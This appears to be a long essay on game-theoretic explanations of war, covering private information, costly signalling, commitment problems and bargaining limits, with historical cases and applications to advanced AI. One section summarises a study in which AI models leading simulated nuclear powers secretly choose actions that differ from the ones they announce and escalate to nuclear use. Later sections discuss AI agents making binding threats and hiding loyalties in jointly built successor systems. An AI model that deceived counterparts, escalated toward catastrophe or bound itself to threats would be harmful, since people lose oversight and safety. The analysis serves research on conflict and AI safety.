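The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Political scientists call this mutual optimism. Fearon notes that Blainey attributed it mostly to irrationality: patriotic fervour, crowd psychology, and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. If that is right, a forecaster immune to these influences could prevent many wars, provided leaders listened to it.

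The political scientist Robert Jervis studied a different mistake, in which leaders misread the other side's intentions. One state buys weapons because it feels unsafe. Its neighbour thinks it is preparing to attack and arms too, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. Two states that only wanted to be left alone can end up close to war. Better forecasting could help here too, because a state that foresaw how its neighbour would see its weapons could choose less threatening ones or explain itself earlier.

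### Russia and Japan in 1904

The Russo-Japanese War fits Blainey's argument unusually well. The two empires were competing over Korea and Manchuria, and through 1903 Japan repeatedly offered compromises. The Tsar and his advisers didn't want a war in Asia, which they saw as a waste of resources in the wrong place. But they made no real concessions, because they were almost certain that Russia would win and doubted that Japan would dare to attack. When Japan's leaders decided on war in February 1904, their army's chief of staff put their chances of winning at fifty-fifty if they attacked at once.

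If "almost certain" means 90%, the two estimates add up to 140%, so a deal would have been possible only if the war's total cost came to at least 40% of what was at stake.

Japan seems to have had the better forecast. It won the war, though one victory isn't enough to establish whether its odds were 50% or 80%. Its intelligence service understood the Russian forces in the region well, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their largely untested army. Most European observers shared Russia's low opinion of that army. The British did not, because they had recently become Japan's allies and had seen more of it.

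At least some of Russia's error looks avoidable, since another government had worked out roughly how capable the Japanese military was. The rest depended on things Japan kept secret, such as its plan of attack. Even a perfect Russian forecast might not have prevented the war. *Information, Commitment, and the Russo‐Japanese War of 1904–1905* lists a commitment problem among the primary causes, along with failures of information that came partly from domestic politics in both countries.

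Fearon's main objection to explanations like Blainey's is that simple error doesn't explain why governments fail to share what they know. A government that knows its enemy has secrets should also know that its own estimate is missing something. Both sides would gain by pooling their information, because that would reveal deals that both prefer to fighting. Japan had reasons not to share its information with Russia. Russia would not have believed a boast about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder.

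### Can rational enemies both be optimistic?

Fey and Ramsay (2007) took the objection further in *Mutual Optimism and War*, arguing that rational enemies don't even need to share information, because each can learn from the other's willingness to fight.

In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, whoever has the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. If Alice rolls a 4, she would win more often than she lost against a random number, so the bet looks good. But Bob can make the same calculation and won't play with a 3 or less, so if he agrees, he has at least a 4 and Alice can't win. With a 5, she would win as often as she lost against a 4, 5 or 6, and still pay the fee. Each would therefore play only with a 6, but then they would always tie and lose the fee, so neither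 ever plays.

Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism can't cause a war between countries with private reports on the quality of their troops, provided that war requires both sides to be willing and either can choose a settlement up to the last moment. The result holds even with some kinds of imperfect reasoning, such as taking reports at face value.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reject those conditions. Their own model works like this when put into the prize example. A holds 10 of the 100 and wants more. A may be strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance. A knows which, but B doesn't. After costs of 10, a strong A will fight unless it gets 60, while a weak A will settle for 20. B makes one offer:

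| B's offer | If A is weak | If A is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | A accepts, B keeps 80 − 40 = 40 | A accepts, B keeps 40 |
| 20 | A accepts, B keeps 80 | A fights, B expects 30 − 10 = 20 |

The generous offer always prevents war, but if A is weak it gives away 40 that B could have kept. If B thinks strong and weak are equally likely, the low offer is worth 50 to B on average, so B makes it, and war follows half the time. B will make the low offer whenever it thinks A is less than two-thirds likely to be strong. War then breaks out exactly when both sides are optimistic, with B thinking A is probably weak and A knowing it is strong.

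Fey and Ramsay object that in models like this, B is no longer optimistic once A refuses. B now knows that A is strong and would offer 60, but the game doesn't allow a second offer. Slantchev and Tarar reply that with three or more possible levels of strength for A, B may still be optimistic after a refusal. They also argue that if B could stop the war at any moment by reopening talks, B would never concede anything and A would be stuck with 10 forever. In real life, A would attack, because even a weak A expects 20 from fighting.

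Slantchev and Tarar seem to be right about wars, since a country can usually start one without its enemy's consent. Fey and Ramsay's logic applies better to contests that both sides must agree to, such as bets. But in the example, B's 50% estimate may be exactly right given what it knows, and the low offer is its best choice, so its optimism isn't a misjudgement. Better reasoning helps only if it lets B work out A's strength from evidence it already has.

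### When learning more brings war closer

In all these models, the sides would settle if they knew everything about each other. B would rather give a strong A 60 and keep 40 than fight and expect 20. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that this gives a strange account of 1939, because it implies that Britain and France would have met Hitler's demands if they had known what those demands were.

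Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims at first. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, a senior official at the Foreign Office, thought that Hitler might go on to expand eastwards but that nobody should rush to that conclusion. Britain and France then made larger and larger concessions, in the hope that one would be enough. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain became increasingly confident that nothing it was willing to give would satisfy Hitler, and learning this made war more likely. A few days before the war, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler.

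Perhaps the misjudgement was on the other side, and Hitler attacked Poland because he thought Britain was bluffing. Some evidence supports this. On 25 August, Hitler ordered an attack for the next day, then cancelled it within four hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy wasn't ready to fight. On 31 August he still expected Britain and France to stay out.

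Powell accepts that Hitler probably wouldn't have provoked the crisis that spring if he had known Britain would fight. Hitler expected Germany's relative strength to peak between 1943 and 1945, and would have preferred to wait. But by the summer of 1940 Britain had repeatedly refused to make terms, and Hitler attacked it anyway. Powell concludes that a better forecast would have delayed the war but not prevented it. As he says, this is a judgement about something that never happened, and a delay of several years could have mattered a great deal. Still, the case shows that better understanding can lead two sides to fight if neither can trust the other to keep a deal as power shifts.

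### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how well AI models predict each other in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. They had 30 options, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores.

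| Model | Average forecast error | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

Payne calls the models generally accurate, but a forecast could confuse border incursions with all-out conventional war and still count as close, because the two are only 50 points apart on the scale.

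The worst prediction errors came when a deadline changed what a player had to lose. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games that it lost all four it played against other models. With deadlines, it won six of eight. In one of those, it mostly held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign one turn before the deadline, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be cover for a real strike, but still predicted another threat.

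Recognising a spiral of fear didn't reliably stop it. Claude once described such a spiral and stepped back from it. But in a game against itself, it described another and still launched a nuclear campaign, arguing that backing down would show every rival that pressure worked.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from symbolic gestures to surrender, and the mildest action that any model chose was to return to the starting positions. The rules gave the models little reason to concede. Territory went to whichever side escalated more, one side's gain was the other's loss, and every game produced a winner. The game had no equivalent of the 20 that two sides save by not fighting over the prize. The scenarios also included warnings that the models would lose their allies or their regime if they backed down. The game rewarded winning, and Claude, the best forecaster,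 used its forecasts to win eight of its twelve games against the other models.

Payne also reports that high mutual credibility, where each side believes the other's signals, sped up escalation instead of deterring it. This finding rests on three games in which a model played itself. Two copies of Claude found each other highly credible, but they used nuclear weapons on turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible and played all 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while two copies of Gemini, which didn't trust each other, used them on turn 1. The three pairs also played different scenarios. At most, the Claude game shows that believing an enemy's threats doesn't guarantee restraint.

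### When only one side forecasts well

Skill at this game may not carry over to real politics, where leaders don't get a list of 30 options the enemy might choose from. Wars between great powers are also rare, so even an excellent forecaster has few past cases to learn from, and many of the relevant facts are secret.

But suppose one side gets a much better forecaster. In the prize example, both sides began by thinking they had a 70% chance of winning. If A corrects its estimate to 50% and B doesn't, A will accept 40 and B still wants 60. The only division both will accept is therefore 40 for A and 60 for B, which leaves A no better off than it expects to be if it fights. If B's estimate were 75%, they couldn't reach a deal. Japan was in roughly this position in 1904. A could show B its forecast, but B has good reason to distrust a forecast from A that implies B should ask for less.

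One-sided forecasting can even cause a war that would not otherwise have happened. In the earlier example, where A may be strong or weak, suppose B thinks A is 70% likely to be strong. B then offers 60, and peace is certain. Now suppose B gets a forecaster that identifies A's strength correctly 80% of the time. When it reports that A is weak, the chance that A is strong falls to about 37%, so B makes the low offer. A strong A gets that offer one time in five and fights, so the risk of war rises from zero to 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. B should still use the forecaster, because its average payoff rises from 40 to 46.8.

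If B had initially thought A was equally likely to be strong or weak, the same forecaster would have cut the risk of war from 50% to 10%. A perfect forecaster would remove the risk in both cases, because B would always offer exactly enough. But a weak A would then always get 20, whereas an uncertain B might have offered it 60, so A has good reason to keep B uncertain.

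## Why would good reasoners fight when each hides what it knows?

A country that benefits from its enemy's uncertainty has a reason to preserve it, even though that uncertainty can lead to a war both sides would rather avoid. Fearon's first explanation for war between rational states is based on these conflicting motives.

This example changes the odds in the earlier version of the prize of 100, where B makes a single offer without knowing whether A is strong or weak. A strong A now wins a war with probability 0.8, and a weak A with probability 0.4. After costs of 10, a strong A expects 70 from war and a weak A expects 30. B knows only that A has a 25% chance of being strong.

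| B's offer to A | If A is weak | If A is strong | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Peace, B keeps 30 | Peace, B keeps 30 | 30 |
| 30 | Peace, B keeps 70 | War, B expects 20 − 10 = 10 | 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 10 = 55 |

B makes the low offer, accepting a 25% risk of war to get better terms. Slantchev (2005) calls this a risk-return trade-off in *Causes of War*.

If B knew A's strength, it would offer just enough to avoid a war each time and would average 60. Without that knowledge, B averages 5 less, because a war destroys 20 and has a one-in-four chance of happening.

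### Why A can't just say so

A strong A could tell B that it is strong. But if B offered 70 to any A that said so, a weak A would say the same and gain 40. B therefore learns nothing from the claim and offers 30 anyway. Fearon proves a general version of this. If announcements don't directly affect either side's payoff, then in any equilibrium where the side making the demand doesn't choose at random, that side makes the same demand whatever the other announces, and the risk of war stays the same.

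Fearon asks why German leaders in July 1914 didn't ask Russia and Britain what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. Russia volunteered an answer on 21 July, when its foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. But Russia would have given the same warning even if it meant to back down, and the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

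On the German side, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg hid how firmly his country stood behind Austria, because the truth would have made Germany look like the aggressor to the British public and to Social Democrats at home. For the same reason, he avoided asking Britain pointed questions and pretended to go along with British proposals for a peace conference. The British Foreign Secretary, Lord Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany could no longer back down easily.

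### Signals that cost something

B might believe that A is strong if A does something a weak A would not do. Fearon lists five common examples: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public promises that a leader would be punished for breaking. For this to work, a weak A must lose more by taking the action than it could gain by bluffing, and a strong A must lose less than it gains by being believed.

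This condition is hard to meet. In the example so far, a strong A gets 70 whether or not B believes it is strong, so it gains nothing by convincing B. Suppose instead that once B knows A's strength, the two split the 20 that peace saves. A strong A then gets 80 and a weak A gets 40. A strong A now gains 10 by convincing B, but a weak A gains 40 by fooling B. A military parade that costs a strong A and a weak A the same amount can't show B which one it faces, because any cost high enough to deter a weak A would already have deterred a strong one.

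Running a risk of war is a better signal, since a strong A minds war less. Suppose A mobilises its army, and this carries an 80% risk of war before anyone can negotiate. A strong A averages 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 70 = 72, slightly better than the 70 it expects from war. A weak A averages 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40, no better than admitting weakness. With any lower risk, a weak A would mobilise too. Mobilising therefore shows that A is strong, but it only cuts the overall chance of war from 25% to 20%.

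Fearon warns that costly signals can make war more likely. If B had thought A was 70% likely to be strong, B would have offered 70 and there would have been no risk of war. But if A had been strong and had mobilised in the hope of getting 80, it would have raised that risk from zero to 56%.

Fighting battles can also signal strength. In one of Slantchev's examples, each battle costs a weak country $500 million and a strong one $100 million, and either country gets a settlement worth $2.5 billion if it convinces the enemy that it is strong. Five battles would cost the weak country everything it could gain by bluffing, but would still leave the strong one $2 billion ahead. This would explain why most wars between states end in a compromise, and why half of them last less than six months. But it fits civil wars badly. Of the 123 fought between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted more than five years, and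 the two sides surely didn't need that long to learn each other's strength.

Sometimes a side fights partly to show third parties that it would be hard to subdue. Fearon suggests that this may be part of why Finland and the Chechens fought much larger opponents.

### A limit on every bargaining procedure

Perhaps B's single take-it-or-leave-it offer is to blame, and cleverer parties would agree on better rules. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that for a simple sale no rules are good enough. A seller owns one object that a buyer may want, and each knows what it is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. The theorem assumes that:

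- the two values are independent, each can fall anywhere within a range, and the ranges overlap;
- both care only about average gains, and the object's value to them doesn't depend on how much money they have;
- either can refuse to take part if, knowing their own value, they expect to lose by it;
- no outsider puts in money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining game has an equilibrium in which the object is sold exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. Even when both parties reason perfectly, some worthwhile sales must fail or some bad ones must go through.

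To cover every possible game at once, the proof uses a hypothetical broker who asks both parties for their true values and then plays the game for them, using their own strategies. If either party could gain by lying to the broker, the original strategies couldn't have been an equilibrium. So the proof only needs to consider procedures in which honesty is each party's best policy, and it takes a lot to give both parties that incentive.

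For example, the broker could charge the buyer the seller's stated value and pay the seller the buyer's stated value. Neither could improve their own price by lying. But if the object is worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 60, and somebody has to supply the other 20. When both values are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the smallest subsidy that makes every worthwhile sale happen averages about 16.7, which is as much as the average gain from the sales.

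Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure in this case completes a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. In one simple game that achieves this, both name a price at the same moment and, if the buyer's is higher, trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of their value plus 25, and the buyer bids two-thirds of theirs plus about 8.3. With values of 40 and 60, the seller asks for 51.7 and the buyer bids 48.3, so they miss a gain of 20. About 44% of the worthwhile sales fail in this way, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties lose only about 16% of the possible gains.

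How much private information hinders trade depends heavily on the conditions. Suppose an object is worth either 10 or 40 to the seller and either 0 or 30 to the buyer, with equal chances. Because no values in between are possible, the only worthwhile sale is from a seller at 10 to a buyer at 30, and both gain at a fixed price of 20. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that two parties can sometimes trade efficiently when the object's value to them depends on their wealth. It also cites many results in which the losses disappear as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, but two hostile governments can't bring in many competitors. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) finds that private information eliminates at most half of the possible gains if the median buyer values the object more than the median seller does.

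Unlike a buyer and seller, two sides facing a possible war know from the start that some peaceful deal would be better than fighting. War therefore needs a separate result, which Fey and Ramsay (2011) provide in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*. They show that when the hidden fact is military strength and the losses from war are small enough, every bargaining procedure that always lets either side reject a deal and fight carries some risk of war.

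The prize example shows why. A procedure that always ended in peace would have to give a weak A the same share as a strong A, because the weak one could copy whatever the strong one did. A strong A won't take less than 70, which leaves at most 30 for B. But B expects 50 from fighting a weak A and 10 from fighting a strong one, or 40 on average, so B would rather fight. Together the two sides need at least 110, but the prize is only worth 100. An outside power could close the gap by adding 10, a kind of subsidy that Fey and Ramsay discuss.

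If each side lost 20 by fighting instead of 10, a strong A would need only 60 to accept peace, and B only 30. A fixed split of 65 for A and 35 for B would then be better than war for both sides, whether A was strong or weak. But if the rules let B make a final offer, B might still risk war by offering A less, so whether they fight can depend on the bargaining procedure.

Fey and Ramsay find that secrets about the cost of war are less dangerous than secrets about strength. In another of Slantchev's examples, a country has a 65% chance of winning territory worth $10 billion, at a cost of $2 billion. It doesn't know whether war would cost its rival $1 billion or $4 billion. In either case, both countries would do better splitting the territory 65 to 35 than fighting. Yet if the first country can make a final demand, it asks for everything and accepts a 30% risk of war, because that brings an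 average of $8.35 billion, while the largest demand its rival would be certain to accept brings $7.5 billion. Wise parties could avoid that war by adopting the fixed split, but the first country would have to give up its right to make a final demand.

### Better detection against better bluffing

B doesn't have to take A's word if it can infer A's strength from satellite images, budgets and past behaviour. If its analysts judge A's strength correctly 90% of the time, for example, B can match its offer to their reports, and the risk of war falls from 25% to 2.5%.

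Now suppose A gets better at faking the signs of strength. If a weak A can pass for strong more than 15% of the time, a report of strength is no longer convincing enough for B to offer 70. B goes back to offering 30 whatever the analysts say, and the risk jumps back to 25%, even though the analysts still recognise a strong A as often as before. General capability includes skill at both bluffing and detecting bluffs, and no general argument shows that detection will stay ahead.

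A capable party can also steer another without saying anything false. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives a small example with a cautious player who judges each move by the worst result it could lead to. The opponent truthfully commits to what it would do if the cautious player went left. The cautious player then goes left instead of right, and the opponent's payoff rises from 2 to 3. A reasoner who is told something true therefore also has to consider why the other party chose to disclose it.

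### When silence gives the secret away

If A is weak, it can claim to be strong but can't prove it. If A can prove how strong it is without losing anything, and B knows this, A may be unable to keep its strength secret.

Suppose there are five equally likely levels of strength, and an A that proves its level gets 40, 50, 60, 70 or 80. If B gave every silent A the average, 60, the two strongest would do better by proving their strength. Those still silent would average 50, so the A at 60 would prove its strength too, and then the A at 50. Only the weakest would stay silent, so B would know that any silent A is the weakest. Economists call this unravelling. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) credits the argument to Grossman and Hart (1980), Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981).

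Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, found that some people communicated more than the theory predicted when their information was verifiable and less when it wasn't.

Unravelling can stall for several reasons. Proof may take a lot of resources to produce, or B may suspect that a silent A has no way to prove anything. A's evidence may rule out some levels of strength without establishing the true one. Unravelling can also stall when whoever sees the proof has the bargaining power to use it to take the whole surplus. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies such cases and concludes that the ability to disclose can even leave the discloser worse off. B's take-it-or-leave-it offer is one example. A strong A that proved its strength would get 70, which is what it expects from war, so it has no reason to prove it.

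Military secrets are most troublesome when proving a country's strength does harm. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, describe a country with a weak point in one of two places. Its enemy would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it won't attack without knowing where the weak point is. But inspectors who came to measure the country's strength would also find the weak point.

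Suppose an attack on the weak point would reduce what A gets by 15. Even if B shares the savings from peace, a strong A that admits inspectors gets 80 − 15 = 65, less than the 70 it expects from war. So it keeps the inspectors out. B then thinks A is probably weak and offers only 30, so they fight. Japan had a similar reason for secrecy in 1904.

The problem would disappear if A could prove its chance of winning without revealing its weak point, because unravelling could then proceed. But the two facts may be hard to separate. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of an AI system that could prove its intentions only by sharing its full source code or its neural network's parameters, which might also expose exploitable information.

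### Disclosure with a condition attached

The paper's solution is for A to admit the inspectors only if B has bound itself to offer a fair share and not to exploit the weak point. In the model, before disclosing anything, each party submits a rule that takes the other's rule into account. If the rules match the ones both expect, the parties reveal everything and carry out an agreed plan. If one party submits a different rule, the other keeps its secrets and punishes that party.

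DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such rules can sustain, in equilibrium, any achievable outcome in which every party, whatever it privately knows, gets at least what it could expect if the others punished it, including some outcomes with no waste. The rules also avoid the buyer and seller's problem, because the two no longer have to rely on reports that either could falsify. If the seller can prove a value of 40 and the buyer a value of 60, each on condition that they trade at the midpoint, they trade at 50.

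The theorem needs strong assumptions. Nobody can fake a disclosure, and each party can make a commitment that depends on the other's and that the other can verify. The parties must also share a source of random numbers that both trust and start with the same probabilities for the hidden facts. The published version, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), says that neither human institutions nor AI systems of the time had the necessary transparency and ability to commit. Whether AI systems could ever read one another reliably enough is an open question.

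Clifton argues that if agents have these abilities, an equilibrium without waste is always available, so agents that fail to disclose conditionally must be unable to do so. Capable agents might build the missing tools, but perhaps not in time. They may be able to start a destructive war well before they can design successors that others can inspect, and an agent that stops to build such a successor may fall behind its rivals. Some secrets may also be too complicated to share. If a whole civilisation's willingness to fight depends on a vast number of details, a rival may have to run enormous simulations to discover it.

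Even if A and B hid nothing, they would still have to agree on terms. Leaving the weak point aside, conditional disclosure could sustain peaceful agreements that give B anywhere from 40 to 60 on average. The difference of 20 is what they save by not fighting, and each could still insist on all of it.

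## Can more capable agents make promises that others can rely on?

Suppose A and B have no secrets from each other and have agreed on terms. The deal can still fail if one of them will later be strong enough to break it and will gain by doing so. This is Fearon's second explanation for war between rational states, and it involves no mistakes or hidden information.

Suppose A and B are competing for a prize of 100 this year and another 100 next year. If they fight this year, the winner takes both prizes, and each side loses 10 from the war. A would win 80% of the time now, but B is growing quickly, and next year A would win only 20% of the time. Both sides know all this.

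Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to A and 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 to B. Both would prefer a peaceful deal in which A takes the whole prize this year and B hands over 55 next year, which is worth 155 to A and 45 to B.

But B will be strong by next year. A could then expect only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 from fighting, so B can offer 10 instead of the 55 it promised, and A will do no better by refusing. Peace therefore gives A 100 now and 10 later, for a total of 110. Since this is much less than the 150 A can expect from attacking now, A attacks.

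Even if A were the tougher bargainer next year, it couldn't get more than 30, because B would expect 70 from fighting. A's total would then be 130, which is still too little.

No improvement in reasoning closes this gap, and better foresight can even create it. Suppose A hadn't noticed B's growth and expected to win 80% of the time next year too. It would accept 80 this year, expecting another 80 next year, because 160 is more than it could get by fighting. A would get much less than it expected next year, but there would be no war.

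According to Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down in this way if the amount the rising side could secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Here B could secure 30 by fighting now and 70 by fighting next year, a gain of 40, while peace saves only 20. The speed of the change matters as much as its size, because if the same change were spread over many years, the gain in any one year might never exceed that year's savings. If A's chance of winning fell only to 60% next year, B would have to leave A 50, and peace would be worth as much to A as war.

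### Other ways in which power can shift

Fearon's other two commitment problems are surprise attacks and bargaining over things that are sources of power. Powell argues that both work through the same mechanism.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of a single prize of 100 with costs of 10 for each side, whoever launches a surprise attack first wins 65% of the time. Each side then expects 65 − 10 = 55 from striking first. No division gives both sides 55, so at least one will be tempted to attack whatever they agree to. If both rush to strike and each is equally likely to get there first, they average 40, while an even split that neither could break would give each of them 50. But a side that keeps talking lets the other strike first, which lowers its own chance of winning from 65% to 35%. With these costs, at least one side will be tempted to attack under any agreement once striking first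 wins more than 60% of the time.

In one example of the other case, a state is asked to give up a border region that would make its rival stronger. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967. The state might accept the loss if it could rely on the rival's promise to stop there, but a stronger rival can always ask for more.

This needn't lead to war. In a model of Fearon's that Powell examines, the stronger side keeps asking for a little more, and the weaker side always finds giving in no worse than fighting. The two fight only if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, causes a jump in the stronger side's power. In Fearon's version even a small jump is enough if both sides are patient, but Powell shows that this depends on how the model treats the losses from war. If war destroys 20% of everything at stake, a fight is guaranteed only if one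 concession raises the stronger side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points, and few rivers or ridges would raise it that much.

Powell adds a version in which factions of the same country can't rely on each other's promises. Suppose war destroys 20 of the 100 and each country has an even chance of winning the other 80. B expects 40 from war, so it will concede up to 60. A's government takes 80% of whatever A gets if it stays in office and 20% if it doesn't. It has an even chance of staying in office after a settlement, but is certain to stay if it wins a war. The best settlement is worth 0.5 × 48 + 0.5 × 12 = 30 to the government, and war is worth 0.5 × 64 = 32. So it fights, even though its country could get 60 by settling and expects only 40 from war. The domestic opposition would gladly promise the government a larger share in return for settling, but nobody could make the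 opposition keep that promise once it was in office.

Keeping the peace by deterrence can also be expensive enough to tempt a state into war. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. He feared the cost would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

### How well does the explanation hold up?

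Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) object in *The Armed Peace* that this theory explains how wars start but not how they end. In the two-year example, the winner takes everything and the loser's future strength no longer matters. But 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended before either side won a total military victory. If two enemies can make peace while their promises are as unreliable as before, it is hard to see how unreliable promises caused the war.

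In one model of war, large and rapid shifts in power are necessary for war but not sufficient. Peace also depends on each side being able to threaten a surprise attacker with a long war. That threat is hard to believe because both sides would rather settle as soon as they can, and it becomes more believable only after fighting has destroyed much of what they could have shared. Two rational states with no secrets can therefore fight until they have lost more than the prize was worth.

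I think this objection weakens the simple model as an account of how real wars unfold, but not the point about reasoning. The states in Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model also reason perfectly and fight because they can't make the right promises and threats believable.

Historical evidence can't easily separate the commitment problem from private information, since states usually have secrets and shifting power at the same time. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2017) therefore used laboratory experiments to isolate the effect of each. The commitment problem made people fight much more often. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference.

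The second result comes from situations where the players already had a strong reason to fight, so uncertainty may have had little to add. It therefore doesn't show that secrets are harmless. The first result is more useful here because it shows that people fight more when they can't make binding promises, as the theory predicts. But we can't infer from it how governments or AI systems would behave with far more at stake.

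A technology that made one state much stronger almost overnight would severely test states' ability to make promises that others can rely on. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* treats superintelligence as such a technology and concludes that commitment problems, more than private information, create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops it.

### Promises that depend on other promises

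B would be better off if it could bind itself now, because A would then have no reason to attack. People sometimes bind themselves by handing a decision to someone else. AI systems might have more options, such as rewriting their own code.

In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) worked out how much such commitments could achieve if each player's commitment could depend on the other's. In one of their examples, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma, and each can hire a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer but is aggressive towards everyone else, while a tough lawyer is always aggressive. With the sealed-bag traders' payoffs, two flexible lawyers earn their clients 2 each. A client who switches to a tough lawyer makes the other lawyer aggressive too, and gets 1. So both spouses hire flexible lawyers and cooperate, even though they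 play only once.

"A Commitment Folk Theorem" proves that in any two-player game, commitments that depend on the other player's commitments can sustain the same range of payoffs as the folk theorem allows when a game is repeated, even though either player can still play the original game without committing to anything.

Agents have to word these commitments carefully. If two shops each promise to undercut the other's price by $50, they can't both keep their promises, whatever prices they set. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by making each commitment depend on the other commitment rather than on the action it produces. Similarly, a flexible lawyer responds to the kind of lawyer on the other side without waiting to see what that lawyer does.

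In the two-year example, B could commit to handing over 55 next year on condition that A commits to not attacking. But A has to be able to read B's commitment and know that B can't undo it. Kalai and colleagues assume both, and describe their commitment devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life. A more capable B could make its commitment harder to undo, but next year's B will be more capable still and would gain 45 by undoing it.

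### A successor that carries out the treaty

Clifton describes another possibility for advanced AI systems, sometimes called a value handshake, in which the two sides jointly build a new system whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In the example, A and B would give the new system control of next year's prize, and it would pay 55 to A and 45 to B. B would have no promise to break, because it would no longer hold the prize.

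This works only if the successor can resist B even when B is at its strongest, or if B gives up the resources that would have made it strong. Both sides also need to be able to check what the successor will do. If B could hide a loyalty to itself in the design, A would still have to trust B.

The successor must also be ready before A loses its advantage. If building it takes a year, that advantage will be gone by then, so A has to choose between attacking now and trusting B to complete the project. An inspection that takes as long has the same drawback.

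If these conditions hold, greater capability could solve a problem that reasoning alone can't. B should be willing to take part, because 45 is more than the 30 it expects from war.

### The race to commit first

An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can usually also bind itself to carry out a threat. Suppose again that two sides dispute a single prize of 100, with even odds, and each expects 40 from war. They would normally split the prize equally. If A binds itself to fight unless it gets at least 59, and B learns of this before committing itself, B's best choice is to accept 41. B could do the same to A. If both bind themselves before either learns of the other's commitment, they fight.

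| | B waits | B commits to demanding 59 |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 41, 59 |
| **A commits to demanding 59** | 59, 41 | 40, 40 |

This is a game of Chicken. A should commit unless B is at least 90% likely to have committed too. If nothing distinguishes the two sides, each commits 90% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. They then fight 81% of the time and get about 42 each on average, compared with 50 each if neither could commit.

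Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who judge actions only by their consequences are especially prone to commitment races. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat whenever that is its best remaining option, even if someone deliberately made the other options worse. This makes it a good target for threats, and it is also willing to threaten others. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the others do, possibly before it has thought carefully about which commitments are wise.

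Demands can be dangerous even when they aren't greedy. Two AI systems might each commit to punishing anyone who tries to bully them, but have slightly different ideas of a fair division. When they meet years later, each could mistake the other's honest offer for bullying, and neither could back down.

Skill at prediction can be a handicap in such a race. If B can predict that A will commit, B's best reply is to wait and settle for 41. A has much less to gain by committing against an opponent that won't notice the commitment.

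One defence is to be less accommodating. Clifton points to a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for bargaining between agents with different standards of fairness. In this example, B would follow the proposal by accepting a demand for 59 only 52% of the time and otherwise fighting. A would then average 0.52 × 59 + 0.48 × 40 = 49.9, slightly less than it could get by asking for an even split.

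The defence works only if A knows about it before committing. Once A has committed, B would do slightly better by always giving in, so B also needs to be disposed to resist anyway. If A sincerely believes that 59 is fair and won't ask for less, A and B will fight almost half the time.

### When a little more credibility makes things worse

Clifton warns that a small improvement in credibility could encourage more parties to make threats. Partial progress may therefore not help, even if perfect credibility would let parties keep every useful promise.

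Suppose only A can bind itself to demand 59. If B believes the commitment is real, B accepts 41. If not, B holds out for an even split, and A's commitment forces A to fight.

| Chance that B believes A | A's average if it commits | What A does | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 47.6 | Splits the prize equally | 0% |
| 60% | 51.4 | Commits | 40% |
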